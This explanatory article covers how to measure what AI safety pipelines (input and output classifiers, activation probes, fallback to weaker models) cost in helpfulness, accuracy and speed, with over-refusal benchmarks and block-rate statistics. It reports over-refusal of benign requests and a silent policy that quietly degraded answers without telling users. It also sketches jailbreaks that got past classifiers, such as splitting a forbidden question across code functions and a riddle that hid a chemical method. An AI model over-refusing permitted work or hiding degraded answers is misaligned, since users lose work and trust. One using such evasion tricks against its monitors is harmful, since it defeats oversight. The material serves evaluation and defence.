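# Measuring what safety pipelines cost a language model in helpfulness, accuracy and speed

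## What is a safety pipeline, and what can it cost?

A safety pipeline is a language model together with everything its developer puts around it to stop misuse. A guard layer is any component outside the model's trained weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds) that checks, blocks, reroutes or alters requests or answers for safety. Guard layers are also called safeguards, guardrails, filters or monitors. OpenAI and Anthropic use them to check every request to models like GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, mainly to keep people from getting help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

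Guard layers can also affect benign requests, meaning those that the developer's stated policy is meant to allow. Such a request can be refused, answered by a weaker model, or answered correctly after a short delay. The capability tax is the pipeline's loss from these effects on benign requests, compared with the same model without its guard layers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer pastes a login routine into a chat window and asks why it crashes when the password is very long. This is an ordinary debugging question, but someone trying to break into a server might ask it too, since a crash on overlong input can indicate a flaw that an attacker can use. Pipelines differ in which layers they have and how they order them, but a fairly full one would handle the programmer's question as follows.

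A safety prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model reads before the user's message. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one that sets out when the model must ask for confirmation before doing something risky on a computer. A safety prompt changes the model's input rather than inspecting or blocking anything, so it can make the model more cautious on every request, including harmless ones. Its advantage is that OpenAI can rewrite it quickly if something goes wrong.

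The next stage is an input classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely the prompt is to be harmful. It can stop a request before the main model runs, but its score is based only on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes attackers who split a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments, scattered them across the functions of a piece of code, and told the model to put the question back together.

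Then the model answers or declines. A refusal can come from the model's training rather than from a guard layer, and the user may be unable to tell which. Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", for both. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a separate field names the classifier responsible, but that this field is sometimes empty.

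While the model writes, another check can run on its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). This check is usually a probe, a small classifier that developers train on those numbers. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends probes over a second language model as monitor for this reason. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability score. Cunningham and colleagues average this score over recent tokens so that one odd token does not set off the alarm. In OpenAI's two larger GPT-5.6 models, a suspicious pattern pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. OpenAI blocks the answer if it is harmful. Otherwise, the text resumes after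 a noticeable pause.

A streaming output classifier checks the answer in batches as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. Some of these classifiers receive the answer without the question, which attackers have exploited. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user poses a riddle about marrying "sun's fire" to "sea's gift", and the model replies in the same figurative language. The reply looks like poetry on its own, but combined with the riddle's clues it gives a method for making hydrochloric acid. Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt.

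If nothing has fired, the programmer gets her answer. If something has, the pipeline may refuse the request or fall back by sending it to a less capable model. Anthropic chose fallback for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but is sold with stricter guard layers. If the flag comes before any output, the weaker model writes the whole answer. If it comes partway through, the weaker model continues from the unfinished text, and later turns of the conversation can also go straight to that model. Bricken and colleagues warn that customers who build on the interface have to request fallback on every call, because a flagged call without that request returns a refusal. OpenAI lets the user choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

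### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives each request x a score s(x), and the layer flags x whenever s(x) is above a chosen threshold t. A benign request that scores above t is a false positive, and a harmful one that scores at or below t is a false negative, or miss.

In practice, no value of t avoids both errors, because some benign requests score at least as high as some harmful ones. The programmer's question and an attacker's may be identical, in which case an input classifier gives them the same score and no threshold can separate them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* singles out cybersecurity as a field where it is hard to prevent harm without flagging too much. When a developer lowers t, the layer therefore flags more harmless work along with more misuse.

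In a made-up example, a classifier that screens 10,000 benign requests and 10 harmful ones might flag 5 benign and 6 harmful at a threshold of 0.9, and 100 benign and 9 harmful at 0.5. The lower threshold stops three more attacks but also flags 95 more harmless requests. Each threshold gives an operating point, which is a combination of attacks stopped and harmless requests flagged. We can't tell from the classifier alone which threshold is better, because that depends on how much damage the three attacks would do.

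Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues started from a refusal rate, setting several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. They then measured how well each classifier withstood attack. A check can run at a much lower threshold if its flags only trigger a second, more careful check. In their final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the pair together flagged 0.05%. The 0.05% is a flag rate, a share of all requests, and it doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were benign.

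*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A later breakdown of the cybersecurity rules shows which requests fall within it. The breakdown lists debugging as benign, so blocking the programmer's question would be an error by Anthropic's own standard. If she had asked the model to look for security holes that other models can already find, her request would have been "low-risk dual use", a category in which Anthropic expects to allow many prompts but still blocks a large fraction. If she had asked for a working exploit, Anthropic would intend to block the request even if she owned the server.

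That last refusal is not a false positive, though it may set a professional security tester back a day. A false positive rate depends on what the developer's policy forbids, so a developer can lower the rate by forbidding more requests.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, and in August 2026 Anthropic tried to build one for Fable 5, which had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. It rewrote the rules that define the classifier's scope, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Without a matching figure for misses, though, readers can't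 tell whether fallbacks fell because the classifier became better at distinguishing harmful from harmless content or because it became more lenient.

### Three kinds of cost

Users notice a safety pipeline when it blocks their requests or reroutes them to another model. In June 2026, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. A refusal leaves the user with no answer, while a fallback still provides the weaker model's answer. That answer is nearly as good for a question about protein, but may be worthless for a problem that only the stronger model can solve.

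Answers that a safety layer has quietly made worse are harder to count than refusals, because users would need an unaltered model to compare against. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish static layers, which analyse content without changing it, from dynamic layers, which reword or perturb the user's input to break a possible attack while trying to keep its meaning. Dynamic layers can alter harmless prompts too. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's policy for requests related to building frontier language models was to "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. After an outcry, the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback.

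Safety pipelines also add delay and use more computing, even for requests that no layer flags. Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the average response time of the model with its guardrail minus that of the model alone, and define extra memory use in the same way. Customers pay for some of this. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for the input to a request that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September 2026 it was charging for such blocks in three categories, including biology, so a biologist could be charged for a harmless question that was wrongly blocked. Anthropic said that it wanted to disrupt coordinated attacks and that its false positive rates were lowest in those categories.

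### Capability tax and alignment tax

A related, older phrase is "alignment tax", which in its broad sense covers any added cost of aligning an AI system. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists lost performance, development effort and delay before release.

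In most technical papers, the tax is the performance a model loses when safety training changes its weights. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J is the model's reasoning score, θ₀ is the weights before safety training, and θ is the weights after it. A negative result means the model reasons worse after safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) found this loss in large reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training them to reason made them less safe, and subsequent safety training restored their safety but weakened their reasoning.

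To measure the capability tax, developers compare two systems that have the same weights and differ only in the layers around them. A developer can therefore switch a guard layer off, run the same questions again and see how the results change. It can also move a threshold without retraining the model, whereas work on the alignment tax has to change the training itself. For example, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest.

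The two taxes can move in opposite directions within one release. In OpenAI's tests on benign biology requests, which counted only the model's own refusals, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% of requests and the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. Safety slipped slightly, with the share of acceptable responses to the most severe biology prompts falling from 95.8% to 94.3%. At the same launch, OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity layers so that they blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity, and it warned of friction for benign users. A biologist might have found the new model more forthcoming while a security engineer found it less so, but neither could have told from the refusals alone which part of the system was responsible.

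### Who needs the measurement

A developer has to measure a safety pipeline's effects on helpfulness, accuracy and speed to choose a threshold for it. In Anthropic's first large test of its classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours, by the company's estimate, looking for a single trick that would get a guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) concedes that such a system might not be practical to deploy. A retuned version cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but they gave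 engineers something more specific to work on than a vague complaint about over-caution. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the successor's added computing at about 1%.

The rate on a customer's own traffic matters more to that customer than the average across all traffic. A law firm may never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, while a company that maintains network software may trigger one every hour. But the subject of the work is not a reliable guide. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks on its Astra model may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. Customers who use fallback also have to record which model answered each request, or they will attribute the weaker model's work to the stronger one.

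Regulators face this tradeoff when they ask for more protection. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintained that this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

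## What should be compared with what?

Evaluators can measure the capability tax by running the same tasks with and without the guard layers. Their results can still differ widely because they choose different baselines and count rerouted requests differently.

### The formula and its two parts

Number the tasks from 1 to n. Give task i a weight wᵢ for how much it matters, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let aᵢ be the score on that task without guard layers and bᵢ the score with them, where 1 means solved and 0 means failed. The tax is

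T = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

This splits into one sum over the tasks that a layer flagged and another over the rest:

T = Σ(flagged) wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) + Σ(unflagged) wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Many layers can only pass a request or block it. When such a layer passes a task, the model receives the user's exact words and the user receives the model's exact answer, so the layer doesn't affect accuracy on that task. Scores with and without the layer can still differ, because a model's output is partly random and it may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next, but these differences average out to zero. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it launched Claude Fable 5. It reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Claude Mythos 5, the version with looser guard layers.

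Only the flagged tasks remain, so if all tasks have equal weight, the formula reduces to T = f(A − B). Here f is the share of tasks flagged, A is the share of flagged tasks that the model would have solved without the layers, and B is the share of flagged tasks that the pipeline still solves.

Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 tasks, and the model would have solved 45 of those 50 (90%) without the safety pipeline. If the pipeline sends the flagged tasks to a fallback model that solves 35 of them (70%), the user loses 10 solved tasks, and the overall solve rate falls by 1 percentage point. If the pipeline refuses all 50, the user loses 45 solved tasks, and the rate falls by 4.5 points.

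A and B have to come from the flagged tasks themselves, because two models with similar overall scores may perform very differently on virology, a topic that tends to get flagged.

The unflagged part stops being zero when a layer alters requests or answers instead of blocking them. A safety prompt, for example, applies to every task. Fable 5 launched with a silent limit that altered its answers to requests about building frontier AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the limit's methods included rewording the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, and adding steering vectors, sets of numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction. An outside tester would have counted the weakened answers as unflagged and attributed the weakness to the model. If a test has a time limit, a slow check can also turn a solved task into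 a failed one without flagging anything.

### Choosing a baseline

Anthropic's previous model would be a poor baseline for Fable 5. Comparing the two would show how much the product had improved, and that improvement could be large even if the guard layers were wasting much of the new model's ability.

A "helpful-only" model is a poor baseline too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one that the company uses to test for dangerous abilities. It lacks the usual training against harmful requests, so its weights differ from those of the released model. A comparison with it would count refusals that the released model learned in training as effects of the guard layers.

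The model's own refusals should count as failures in both scores, so that they cancel out when the scores are subtracted. In the example, the bare model fails five of the 50 flagged tasks, and it may have refused some of those five itself. A tester who counts all 50 blocks as losses gets a tax of 5 points instead of 4.5. Running the model both with and without the pipeline corrects this, and the tester doesn't have to work out which refusals came from the model.

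The comparison should also use the same harness, the software that gives the model tasks, runs its commands and collects the results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the benchmark's maintainer got 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% with the same harness and reasoning setting. That two-point difference is twice the tax in the fallback example. Settings can matter even more, and more reasoning effort can lower scores. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scores best at medium effort.

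Even when everything is matched, chance can hide a small tax. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic ran each task 10 times on Mythos and 15 times on Fable, and puts the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, at 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the two errors are independent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to ten points. Comparing the versions task by task would narrow that range, because some tasks are easy for both and others are too hard for both.

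A developer can do better still because it controls the classifiers. It can run the bare model once, have the classifiers score every request and answer without acting on the scores, and then send only the flagged tasks to the fallback model. The unflagged answers are then identical in both columns, so their difference is exactly zero. Suppose that in the 1,000-task example the model solves 80% of the unflagged tasks. Two separate runs would estimate the 1-point tax with a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is too large to be useful. This method reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points.

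It also avoids a less obvious selection bias. Some classifiers flag a task because of what the model has written, so the answers that get through aren't a random sample of its answers. For example, a classifier may be more likely to flag an attempt at a delicate security fix when the attempt is going well. If a tester compares the answers that got through with a fresh run of the bare model, some of the loss caused by flagging will seem to come from unflagged tasks.

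### Which tasks count, and for how much

The sum covers only tasks that the developer's policy allows. In Anthropic's launch tests, with fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic intended that result, so it isn't part of the capability tax. A professional security tester who wants to count those tasks can use the same formula, as long as she says that her sum includes tasks the policy doesn't allow.

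Benchmarks usually weight every item equally. A developer that wants the average effect on its users would weight each type of task by how often people send it, and a customer would weight them by its own mix of work. Weighting tasks by their value can change the result a lot. If each flagged task in the example were worth five times as much as an unflagged one, the tax would rise from 1 point to about 4.2 with fallback, and from 4.5 points to almost 19 with refusal.

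Weights based on traffic are flawed because people stop sending requests they expect a pipeline to block. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, but The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and that Fable was not yet usable for drug development. If a drug company takes its work elsewhere, its requests disappear from the logs and the measured tax falls. Traffic recorded before the safety layer went live would give fairer weights.

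### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a test pair

Anthropic released the two models together on June 9, 2026, with the same weights, which is very nearly what the formula calls for. Fable 5's new classifiers cover four areas:

- cybersecurity, including offensive work such as scouting a network and moving from one hacked machine to the next
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which is training a rival model on Fable's outputs
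- frontier AI development, such as designing training infrastructure or specialised chips

Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, states that Mythos 5 does not include Fable's classifiers. The launch announcement says only that Mythos 5 has safeguards lifted "in some areas". Cybersecurity safeguards are off for the first partners, while selected biologists would get a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on.

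Mythos may not be a completely bare model. Anthropic added Fable's new classifiers to a standard set, which includes older blocks on weapons-related biology and chemistry that it has put on all its recent frontier models. The card for the 5.1 pair describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. If Mythos keeps some layers, both versions fail the tasks that those layers block. Subtracting Fable's score from Mythos's would then measure only the tax from Fable's extra layers, and the full tax would be higher.

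The guarded side of the comparison includes several systems, because Anthropic handles a flagged request differently depending on where it comes from. At launch, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user, while the API returned a refusal unless the developer had requested fallback. With the example's numbers, the loss on the same work would be 1 point in the app and 4.5 points through the API without fallback.

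Requesting fallback doesn't guarantee an answer. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that a flagged request comes back as a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its quota. If that happened to one flagged request in five, the example's tax would rise from 1 point to 1.7. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for one category, requests that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning.

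After a fallback, the API may also keep sending a conversation's later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour. These turns aren't flagged, so an evaluator who scores each turn separately would find losses on them and might conclude that the guard layers were altering answers. It is safer to score the whole conversation or task and count it as flagged if any part of it was. Evaluators who repeat a conversation within the hour should also check which model answered, since the API may still be sending it to the weaker model.

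### Who can run the comparison

In June 2026, few outsiders could use Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia, had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defending important software. Anthropic was working on a broader programme, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported no clear timeline for it.

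The research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic before release, so *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, is a little too strong in concluding that the model could not be independently evaluated. However, both were looking for dangerous abilities, not for any loss of performance caused by guard layers. Companies that publish benchmarks had access only to Fable, and some wouldn't test even that. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, held off because Anthropic stores all prompts sent to these models for 30 days.

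Access has widened since then. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through two verification programmes. A hospital laboratory that is accepted could run its own tasks on both versions and measure how the safeguards affect its results. It's less clear that a benchmarking company would qualify, since Anthropic says the programmes are for "vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists".

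Anthropic publishes some comparisons itself. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. That may be right, but the difference is only 0.7 points, and in September Anthropic reported standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for earlier models on the same benchmark. Unless it paired the 5.2 runs closely, the difference could easily be chance.

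An outsider without access to Mythos can calculate an upper limit on the tax if the layers only pass or block. Testing the guarded version gives f, the share of tasks flagged, and B, the share of flagged tasks that the pipeline still solves. A is unknown but can't exceed 100%, so the tax can't exceed f(1 − B). In the example, that limit is 1.5 points with fallback and 5 points with refusal. If Fable flags 1% of a company's tasks, the tax is at most 1 point when all tasks are weighted equally.

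### The model's ability or the user's service

Benchmark publishers who tested Fable 5 disagreed about what they were supposed to be measuring. Some wanted to know what the model could do, and others wanted to know what a customer would get. The 1,000-task example, with 80% of unflagged tasks solved, gives a different score for each way of counting:

| What the evaluator counts | Tasks solved | Score |
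|---|---|---|
| The model without guard layers | 805 of 1,000 | 80.5% |
| Only tasks that the main model answered itself (answered-only score) | 760 of 950 | 80.0% |
| Fallback answers as the system's own (blended score) | 795 of 1,000 | 79.5% |
| Every refused or rerouted task as a failure (strict score) | 760 of 1,000 | 76.0% |

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis published blended scores for Fable 5, while its competitor Vals AI published both blended and strict scores. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate scores for the tasks Fable handled alone and for the full set, which included tasks where Opus stepped in.

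One reason to measure the model's own ability is that a blended score partly measures a different model. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is advancing doesn't want Opus 4.8's answers counted as Fable's. People who assess danger also need to test the model without its guard layers, because those layers don't help once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities.

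An answered-only score can't show how well the bare model would have done on the tasks where the guard layers acted, because it leaves those tasks out. Outsiders who can't get the bare model may still be tempted to use it as a substitute. It comes close to the bare model's score in the table, but only because the flagged tasks are few and not much easier than the rest.

The case for measuring the service is that the public can't use the bare model. A score that Fable would have earned if it had been allowed to answer doesn't help a biologist choose between subscriptions. The DeepLearning.AI article leans this way, arguing that evaluators should report what a developer can count on in practice as well as the model's peak score.

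Anthropic's June card uses Mythos 5 to show underlying capability and Fable 5 to show what general users experience, "depending on context". Only four of the roughly twenty benchmarks in its summary table have scores for both versions. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, has only a Mythos score, although Artificial Analysis found that Fable refused 9% of the exam's questions. Either score may be the right one for a particular reader, but the tax is the difference between them, which readers can't calculate for most benchmarks in the table.

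One objection to service scores is that they go out of date. Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, and by August it had also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as Fable's fallback for biology, so both f and B had changed since launch. Buyers therefore have reason to date the score and rerun the test later. A score for the bare model would last longer, but most buyers can't get that model.

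## How often do guard layers block harmless requests?

The share of harmless requests that guard layers block depends heavily on which requests a tester sends. Commercial guardrails can block a fifth or more of harmless questions that look dangerous. Anthropic's latest published classifier system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flags about one request in 2,000 in ordinary traffic. Neither figure includes harmless work that a developer has chosen to block.

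### Harmless questions that look harmful

Over-refusal test sets are collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote one of the first, XSTest, by hand. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of false alarm. One kind relies on words with two meanings, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Other kinds cover violent events in history and the private details of fictional characters. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. The researchers classified each answer as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

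In one direct test of a guard layer, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of safe prompts with its standard safety prompt and 14% without it. The weights were the same both times, so the safety prompt caused the 24-point difference. Llama 2 is an old model and the effect may be much smaller today, but anyone with access to a model's safety prompt can repeat the comparison.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated it for OR-Bench. A language model writes toxic requests in ten categories and rewrites each one as a harmless request that still sounds suspicious. A panel of models votes on the results and removes any that are still harmful. A request for help making toxic gas might end up as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. OR-Bench has 80,000 such prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to catch models that answer everything. For the full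 set, the researchers searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, which is quick but can mistake an apologetic answer for a refusal. For a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, they had a language model judge the answers.

They chose that subset because several large models had rejected its prompts, so a high refusal rate on it is partly a result of the selection. Among the models they tested, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

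FalseReject, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), has about 16,000 harmless prompts, in 44 categories, that models are likely to refuse. Several language models work against each other to produce each prompt, starting from a graph of related concepts. One might ask how a pharmacist can recognise a forged prescription. Most of the prompts are training data for reducing over-refusal, and people checked about 1,100 more for testing. The scoring gives credit for a careful answer that helps with the safe part of an ambiguous question.

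All three sets were designed to test a model's own refusals. To measure a guard layer, a tester has to record the layer's decisions separately or run the set with and without it, as XSTest did. The sets also mostly cover everyday dangers like violence, drugs and fraud, while the strictest layers on current models cover biology and hacking. A pipeline could pass every prompt in XSTest and still block "What is protein?", which Claude Fable 5 blocked in June 2026.

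### Commercial guardrails on harmless prompts

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 guardrail configurations on harmless prompts and on attacks. The configurations included commercial services, open classifiers, and general-purpose models instructed to act as moderators. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services tested.

The test used two sets of harmless prompts that seem harmful. PHTest was generated automatically, and the other set is what remained of a public set for testing jailbreak detectors after the harmful prompts were removed for the test. Three more collections contain more ordinary prompts. They include Arena, which draws on questions that people put to chatbots, and a popular list of role-play instructions.

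Kuamr and colleagues report an F1 score for each set, which is easy to misread as the share of prompts that got through. F1 combines precision and recall. Here precision is the share of passed prompts that were harmless, and recall is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail passed. If every prompt in a set is harmless, precision is automatically 1. With r for recall, this gives

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), and therefore r = F1 / (2 − F1)

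Enkrypt's own product scored 0.92 on PHTest. The formula gives r = 0.85 for that score, so the product blocked about 15% of the prompts, not the 8% the score might suggest. The table converts more scores the same way, on the assumption that the researchers counted every prompt in these sets as harmless.

| Guardrail | PHTest | Filtered jailbreak set | Arena | Role-play prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
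| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 5% | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 62% | 10% | 94% |
| Enkrypt AI | 15% | 24% | 5% | 1% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 19% | 24% | 1% | under 1% |

Even the best of the 22 configurations blocked about 19% of the filtered jailbreak set. The strangest result is that Bedrock blocked 94% of the role-play prompts. These prompts typically tell the model to act as something, such as a Linux terminal or a travel guide. Bedrock may have blocked them because many jailbreaks begin the same way. A company whose software starts each request with "act as" would not learn of this problem from Bedrock's much lower block rate on Arena.

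Azure blocked almost none of the harmless prompts in PHTest, but it also let through almost all of the harmful requests in another set, SAGE, where it scored 0.010 out of 1. A guardrail that blocks nothing would have a perfect record on harmless prompts, so a false positive rate should always be reported with a miss rate.

The study's main hypothesis is that any attempt to let fewer attacks through must make a guardrail less useful or less usable. Some of the results fit this hypothesis. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason through a request before judging it, its score on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks, rose from 0.778 to 0.895, but the share of PHTest that it blocked also rose, from about 7% to 30%.

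A guard layer can miss fewer attacks without blocking more harmless requests. GPT-4o with a simple prompt beat OpenAI's Moderation API on all five attack sets and also blocked fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. It was slower, though, and the researchers count delay as a loss of usability. Some changes made both kinds of error worse. Mistral Large already had a detailed set of moderation rules, and also telling it to reason step by step lowered its scores on both PHTest and WildJailbreak.

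These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and most vendors have probably changed them since. The differences in results between prompt sets are likely to last longer than the ranking of the products.

### From a test set to ordinary traffic

A block rate on PHTest is not a forecast of how often users will meet a block. Most people rarely send prompts like these. The rate they experience is an average over the kinds of request they send:

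α = Σ qₖαₖ

Here qₖ is the share of benign requests that belong to type k, and αₖ is the false positive rate for that type. Suppose one benign request in 200 resembles a PHTest prompt, and a guardrail blocks 15% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is then about 0.17%. If half of a customer's benign requests resemble PHTest prompts, as they might for a poison-control service, the same guardrail blocks more than 7.5% of that customer's benign requests.

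Developers can use a test set to find which kinds of request their classifier gets wrong, and a sample of traffic to estimate how much those errors affect the average user.

### Why one classifier has two refusal rates

In Anthropic's first study of its Constitutional Classifiers, the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant. For example, if the guarded and unguarded systems each handled 5,000 conversations and the unguarded one refused 1% of them, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The true increase could then plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.8 points. So 0.38 is a rough estimate, though people often quote it as exact.

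For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, which runs a guard layer on real traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. They ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Users can't react to a layer that is run this way. A user blocked by a live classifier may rephrase the question several times or give up, and either reaction changes the traffic.

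The researchers compare the 0.05% rate with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of almost seven-eighths. But their table of systems lists a production refusal rate of 0.073% for the "last generation", and the fall from that baseline is only about a third. They don't explain why the two older figures differ, but their description of the test suggests several reasons.

The 0.073% figure comes from a reconstruction of the older design, which Cunningham and colleagues built with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. They made the input classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and used the system to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7. They set the system's thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. This largely determined the refusal rate in advance, regardless of the original system's rate.

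The two figures also measure different quantities. The 0.38 is the difference between two refusal rates, each of which includes the model's own refusals. The 0.073% is a refusal rate on production traffic in the first week after deployment. The successor paper calls both a refusal rate, which makes them seem easier to compare than they are. The 0.073% is the better baseline for judging the new design because the same team built and measured both systems, but the comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different models in different periods.

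Two intermediate designs in the table had lower refusal rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system takes much less compute to run, and the researchers also describe it as the most robust, based on how often hired attackers found a serious weakness. The attackers found five in about 569,000 attempts on the 0.036% system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The extra flags may have made the system safer, but these counts are too small to establish it.

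The reconstructed system and the first intermediate one both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. Developers who choose a threshold using public conversations still have to check it on their own traffic.

### What a flag rate leaves out

A flag rate mixes false positives with correct flags. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the layer flags, and α is the false positive rate, the flag rate is

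F = πd + (1 − π)α

With F at 0.05%, the layer flags 5 requests in every 10,000. Some, all or none of those five might be mistakes rather than real attempts to get help with a weapon, and someone has to label a sample of flagged requests to find out. Even without labels, α can't be much higher than F when harmful requests are rare, so this system's average false positive rate on this traffic was at most about 0.05%.

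That average can hide large differences between users. If 1% of all requests were about biology or chemistry and every flag fell on a benign request among them, the layer would flag 5% of those requests and no others. Cunningham and colleagues report a real example, though without numbers. They set a probe and two separate classifiers to refuse the same 0.1% of WildChat, so the systems would have looked equally cautious on general conversation, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

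Flag rates per request, per conversation and per session also can't be compared without knowing how many requests each conversation or session contains. A layer that flags 0.1% of requests at random would interrupt about 5% of sessions if every session had 50 requests. Similarly, a person who sends 1,000 requests in a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. But in practice flags cluster, so many users never see one and a few see them often.

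### When is a block a mistake?

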